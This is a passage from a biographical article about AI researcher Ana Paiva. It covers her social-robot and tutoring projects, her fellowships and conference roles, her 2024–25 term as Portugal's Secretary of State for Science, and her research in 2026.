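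It also could not show whether the effect lasts. According to CORDIS's description of LIREC, the novelty of a robot soon wears off, and most research had looked at first encounters or short interactions. Leite and colleagues studied longer use in *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (2014), in which 16 children played against the iCat once a week for five weeks. The children's ratings of the robot's social presence, and of how engaging and supportive it was, did not fall. In an earlier study by the group, with a less empathic iCat, social presence had declined over five weeks.

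That contrast is encouraging, but it is between different children in different studies, and the later study had no control group. Five games are also very few for judging a relationship. LIREC's question about companions was the right one, but it was still mostly unanswered when the project ended.

### Tutors and teachers

In EMOTE, Paiva returned to tutoring, the subject of her doctorate, but with robots that could respond to a pupil's feelings. According to the University of Birmingham, Ginevra Castellano led the project there, with Susan Bull, the pioneer of open learner models, as a co-investigator. The 2013 paper that reunited Bull and Paiva came from this project. In *The Emote project (2012-2016)*, Paiva describes two applications for the robot tutors, including a game about building a sustainable city.

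GAIPS contributed a method for deciding how such a robot should behave. Researchers often have a hidden person control a robot in early tests, and then try to program the robot to do the same, but the person sees and hears far more than the robot can. In a 2016 paper, Pedro Sequeira, Paiva and colleagues gave the hidden operator only the information that the robot's sensors would provide, so the robot could also use any strategy the operator found. However, the operator may miss better strategies that would become possible with better sensors.

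ANIMATAS reversed the roles and studied what would happen if children taught robots. It was a training network, so trained young researchers were a large part of its intended output. CORDIS lists seven participants besides the coordinator, one of them at INESC-ID's postcode in Lisbon. One of the Lisbon papers, by Silvia Tulli, Paiva and colleagues in 2020, was about a robot that shows a child where its choices fall short so that the child can learn from them.

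### TAILOR and EMPOWER

Unlike the other projects, TAILOR was a network that aimed to reduce the fragmentation of European research on trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is safe, reliable, transparent and respectful of human agency. CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable* lists 58 participants. TAILOR's premise was that trustworthy systems would need to combine machine learning with reasoning and optimisation, because none of these is enough alone. The network planned a research roadmap, five research programmes, doctoral training and a fund to bring in more groups.

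Paiva told DEI that she coordinated one of the network's work packages, the units into which a European project divides its tasks, but she did not say which one. It was most likely the one on learning and reasoning in social contexts, which dealt with AI systems that have to work with people and with each other. She was already researching this subject, and the work package brought the questions about cooperation from her 2018 paper into a European programme on trust. Because the network was so large, it is hard to tell what the work package caused and what its members would have done anyway.

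EMPOWER developed digital tools for the education of children with neurodevelopmental conditions, such as autism. It ran from October 2022 to September 2025, and Paiva was Secretary of State for Science for 14 of those 36 months. Ciência Vitae lists her as principal investigator for the whole period and lists no replacement. Someone else at INESC-ID almost certainly ran the institute's share of the project day to day while she was in government, but it is unclear who.

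## What honours and public offices has she held, and what does she do now?

Paiva won an innovation prize for young engineers in 1991, and several papers she co-wrote won conference awards from 2012 onwards. She received the first of her fellowships, which recognise a whole career, in 2019, when GAIPS was almost twenty years old.

### Fellowships and the academy

The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) elected Paiva a fellow in 2019. According to INESC-ID, EurAI created the title in 1999 for people who have made "significant, sustained contributions" to AI in Europe. APPIA, the Portuguese AI association, had proposed her, according to *EurAI fellow*, a message to its members (Amilcar and Novais, 2019).

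The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made Paiva one of its eleven new fellows in 2023. Members nominate candidates, and a committee of nine existing fellows chooses among them, usually looking for at least ten years of important work. AAAI cited her for helping to develop "embodied agents with social intelligence" and their applications. This covers her work on synthetic characters and robots at GAIPS, but not her earlier work on student models.

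AAAI also considers service to scientific organisations, and Paiva had joined its executive board in 2021. But her citation mentions only research, while the citation for Matthias Scheutz, who became a fellow in the same year as her, also mentions service.

She is also a fellow of ELLIS, a European network for research on machine learning. The year she became a fellow is uncertain, but she was one by April 2024.

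The Lisbon Academy of Sciences elected her a corresponding member, a rank below full member, on 26 June 2026. She joined its section for information sciences and technologies and was sworn in on 2 July. The academy dates from 1779 and officially advises the Portuguese state on language and science policy, according to INESC-ID's *Ana Paiva elected to Lisbon Academy of Sciences* (2026).

Sources disagree about who gave Paiva two honours in 2022. Her website says that the organisation Women in Robotics put her on its list of 50 women to know about, and that IROS, a large robotics conference, honoured her at its 35th anniversary forum. The OECD's biography of her says that IROS chose the 50 women and Women in Robotics chose 35. Her website is probably right, because the number 35 fits the IROS anniversary.

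### Conferences and boards

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so the people who run them have some influence over what the field reads. Paiva was general co-chair of the 2007 meeting of ACII, the main conference on affective computing, in Lisbon. She edited its proceedings with Rui Prada and Rosalind Picard, the MIT researcher who named the field. She also co-chaired IVA 2012, a conference on virtual characters, with three researchers from the United States and Japan.

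She then took on similar work in robotics. Paiva's *Activities* lists her as programme co-chair, with Selma Šabanović, of the 2016 conference on human-robot interaction (HRI) in Christchurch, New Zealand. Programme chairs organise the review and selection of papers. She was also a general co-chair of HRI 2021, which was planned for Boulder, Colorado, but took place online. This shift roughly follows GAIPS's move from on-screen characters to robots.

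Paiva was also an elected board member of IFAAMAS, the foundation behind the main conference on agents, from 2010 to 2016, according to Ciência Vitae. She joined the EurAI board in 2022. From 2014 to 2016 she was on the World Economic Forum's Global Agenda Council on AI and robotics. She was also on the scientific advisory board of Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, though the dates are uncertain. Her biographies list these posts without describing what she did in them, so it is hard to say what difference she made.

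Before she entered the government, she had also assessed research for the European Commission and for the Fundação para a Ciência e a Tecnologia (FCT), Portugal's main public funder of research, which the government oversees. FCT had funded some of her own projects, including AMIGOS.

### Radcliffe and Sweden

Paiva was the 2020–21 Katherine Hampson Bessell Fellow at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study, which brings together scientists, scholars and artists for a year. Radcliffe looks for people with "exceptional promise" and a record of accomplishment, according to INESC-ID's *Ana Paiva Selected as Radcliffe Fellow*. Because of the pandemic, it planned a virtual year with a possible stay at Harvard, so she may have done most or all of the fellowship from Portugal.

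Her project, like the 2018 paper, was about prosocial agents. In Instituto Superior Técnico's *Professor Ana Paiva selected as Radcliffe Fellow*, she says she imagined societies in which machines cooperate with people and "may even influence and change their behaviour". She was particularly interested in altruism, and thought engineers sometimes forget how much the social sciences and the arts can contribute.

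Paiva told DEI that the year helped her shape the area she named "prosocial computing". The 2018 paper had already used that term, so Radcliffe gave her time to develop an existing idea. She later presented it to other audiences, including neuroscientists at Lisbon's Champalimaud symposium in October 2021. No experiment is known to have come directly from the fellowship.

She continued this work in Sweden as a guest professor of the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a large research programme. Paiva's website dates the post to 2022–24, while Academia das Ciências de Lisboa gives 2023–24. The later start is almost certainly correct, because WASP (2023) announced in August 2023 that she had started that January. She may have counted from when she accepted the post. She was already in contact with Umeå, one of her two host universities, where she spoke at the opening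 of a centre for AI research in October 2022.

Her other host was Örebro University, where the plans included robots that encourage people to cooperate. She also wanted to build a research network between the two universities, starting with a workshop, and to bring in others from the programme. WASP described the goal as a new field in which AI "understands, predicts, and promotes social behaviour".

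Paiva told WASP that one reason for this work is that people could lose some of their sense of responsibility towards others as they depend more on decisions made by AI. This is plausible, but it is also a reason for caution about her own solution, because a person who helps a neighbour only when a robot suggests it may be no more responsible than before.

In January 2024 she gave a keynote, "Beyond Algorithms: Engineering Social AI", at WASP's winter conference in Norrköping, and three months later she was in government. Örebro University still listed her as a visiting professor in July 2026, but the page may be out of date.

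### Secretary of State for Science

President Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa appointed Paiva to the government on 5 April 2024, on the proposal of the new prime minister, Luís Montenegro, according to Presidência da República's *Decreto do Presidente da República n.º 41-B/2024* (2024). She joined the Ministry of Education, Science and Innovation under Fernando Alexandre, an economist. The previous government had kept schools and science in separate ministries.

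A Portuguese secretary of state is a junior minister who has almost no independent powers and mainly exercises powers delegated by the minister. Paiva dealt with science, including research funding and researchers' careers, but Alexandre had the final say, so it is often impossible to tell which decisions were hers.

She attended a parliamentary hearing with Alexandre on 10 July 2024, which provides the clearest evidence of her own role. Público's *Ministro aponta quase 100 milhões em dívida a centros de investigação* (2024) attributes two announcements to her.

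The first was about FCT-Tenure, a programme to help institutions hire lecturers and researchers permanently. Paiva said the results would come out on 14 August, rather than in September, as applicants had expected. The previous government had created the programme, with 1,000 posts, so she can take credit for, at most, the earlier date. The number of posts later rose to 1,100.

She also announced that the next national competition for six-year research contracts, due later that year, would be open only at the lowest grade of the research career, *investigador auxiliar* (assistant researcher). This favoured people near the start of their careers. Someone who had spent ten or fifteen years on temporary contracts would have to accept a junior grade or try for a permanent post elsewhere.

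At the same hearing, Alexandre criticised earlier governments for choosing job insecurity by relying on fixed-term contracts, but the new competition would offer more of them. There is a case for offering them anyway, since permanent posts were scarce and young researchers needed some way in, but the change was smaller than the minister's criticism suggested.

#### Insecure jobs

Early in Paiva's term, unions and an association of research grant holders planned to give her a manifesto on this subject at the entrance to a conference in Porto, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *Researchers submit a manifesto to the Government*. The conference was partly about the science of happiness, and the groups called their manifesto "Happiness was ending precariousness".

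They wanted permanent jobs for researchers who had worked for years on temporary contracts, steady funding for those jobs, and an end to the separate legal status of research grant holders. Romeu Videira, of the higher education union SNESup, said FCT-Tenure was a step forward but that institutions had asked for twice as many posts as it would fund. He also complained that the ministry had said nothing on the subject. Mário Nogueira, leader of the teachers' federation Fenprof, suggested the merger of the ministries had partly caused the delay in meeting higher education unions.

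Paiva is not known to have replied directly to the manifesto. Her July announcements met few of its demands. She brought one set of results forward and confirmed another round of temporary contracts, while the unions were asking for a right to permanent employment.

The government's longer-term answer was a new statute for the research career, replacing rules from 1999. Alexandre presented it as a solution to insecure employment. The draft was largely the same as one the outgoing Socialist government had approved in March 2024, so little of it originated with him or Paiva. The government also postponed its own approval until September, so institutions would start filling the FCT-Tenure posts before the terms of the new career were known.

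In November 2024, the union FENPROF objected that the draft had no transitional rules to move long-serving temporary researchers into permanent posts. Without such rules, the statute could improve the terms of permanent jobs but leave these researchers in temporary ones.

#### Late payments and smaller grants

The other main complaint was about money. The ministry calculated that FCT owed universities and research institutions €98.7 million in June 2024. More than 150 institutions were waiting for payment, including a private non-profit association linked to IST, Paiva's school. About 47 per cent of the debt was to research units and laboratories, and 27 per cent was for researchers' jobs.

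Alexandre's slides for the July hearing included the figure, but he did not reach that slide in his opening presentation, and nobody discussed the figure in the four hours of debate. The causes were also in dispute. FCT pays institutions after checking the expenses they submit, so either side can cause a delay. FCT's president, Madalena Alves, said that science needed more investment. University rectors said in *Dívidas da FCT asfixiam tesouraria dos laboratórios científicos* (Amorim, 2024) that the debts left them short of cash and forced them to postpone investments.

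Paiva had been in office for only three months. About €43 million of the debt was more than six months old, so at least that part built up before her appointment. The amount FCT still owed when she left would be a fairer test, but that figure is uncertain.

A dispute about grants followed in May 2025, near the end of her term. FCT rates Portugal's research units and uses the ratings to set their funding. A group of units with the second-highest rating, "Very Good", protested in *Carta Aberta ao Ministro da Educação, da Ciência e Inovação* (2025). The 117 units with that rating had 6,434 researchers, 30.5 per cent of all researchers in units with a positive rating.

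Their basic grant for 2025–2029 was €5,782.92 per researcher, or about €1,157 a year. An average unit of this kind had 55 researchers, so it would get about €64,000 a year, which might pay for one or two staff. The units called this a cut and said the rules for an additional grant were not transparent. They addressed the letter to Alexandre and blamed decisions by the government and FCT. The subject was within Paiva's area, but her part in the decisions is unclear.

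#### AI policy and the end of her term

Little of what Paiva is known to have dealt with in office concerned AI. Another INESC-ID researcher, Alberto Rodrigues da Silva, became Secretary of State for Modernisation and Digitalisation in a different ministry on the day she took office, according to INESC-ID's *In the Media* (2024), so responsibility for technology was divided from the start.

During her term, the Portuguese Government joined an application to run an "AI factory" at MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona that Portugal had helped to buy. The plan included staff in Portugal to help small and medium-sized companies use the machine, and a platform for testing new AI models. The government as a whole made this decision, so it should not be credited to Paiva, though her expertise would have been useful.

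Montenegro's government lost a confidence vote in parliament in March 2025, but he won the election that May and formed another government. According to the government's record, Paiva's last day was 5 June 2025, after 14 months in office. Helena Canhão, a rheumatologist, became Secretary of State for Science and Innovation the next day under Presidência da República's *Decreto do Presidente da República n.º 47-D/2025, de 6 de junho* (2025).

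Alexandre stayed on as minister, and one of the other two secretaries of state from his first team also kept their post. It is not known whether Paiva wanted to continue. She told DEI only that her time in government was a great honour, and that she enjoys political debate and studying science policy. An online encyclopedia still listed her as in office in September 2026, 15 months after she left.

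### Her work in 2026

Paiva returned to academia in June 2025. She is a full professor at IST and a senior researcher at INESC-ID, where she belongs to the research area on AI for people and society. She no longer leads GAIPS.

The Academia das Ciências de Lisboa describes her current subject as responsible AI, with applications in science, health and education. She has worked on education since her doctorate, and responsible AI continues the work on trust she did in TAILOR. Her interest in the use of AI in scientific research is newer and may come partly from her time as Secretary of State, though she has not said so.

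She told DEI that the rise of generative AI has given her course on autonomous agents new relevance. She also thinks that, as AI changes how people learn, teachers should find new ways to use technology while making sure students gain the skills they will need later.

Her work since leaving government is harder to trace. The latest dated talk in Paiva's *Outreach* is the one in Norrköping in January 2024, and the newest conference papers on Ciência Vitae are from 2023. She seems to update these lists rarely, so they may omit newer work. For example, Ciência Vitae still describes ANIMATAS, which finished in 2022, as ongoing. EMPOWER, her latest known European project, ran until September 2025.

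One of the 2023 papers, *The Robot Made Us Hear Each Other*, gives an idea of where her research stood shortly before she entered government. Isabel Neto, Paiva and colleagues tested a robot that guided conversations between children with and without visual impairments. Seventy-eight children took part, 26 of them with a visual impairment. The robot used two styles, intervening often to direct the conversation in one and interfering less in the other.

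The more directive robot was better at balancing how much each child spoke. But the children felt that their classmates listened to them more when the robot was less directive, which a designer who measured only speaking time would have missed.
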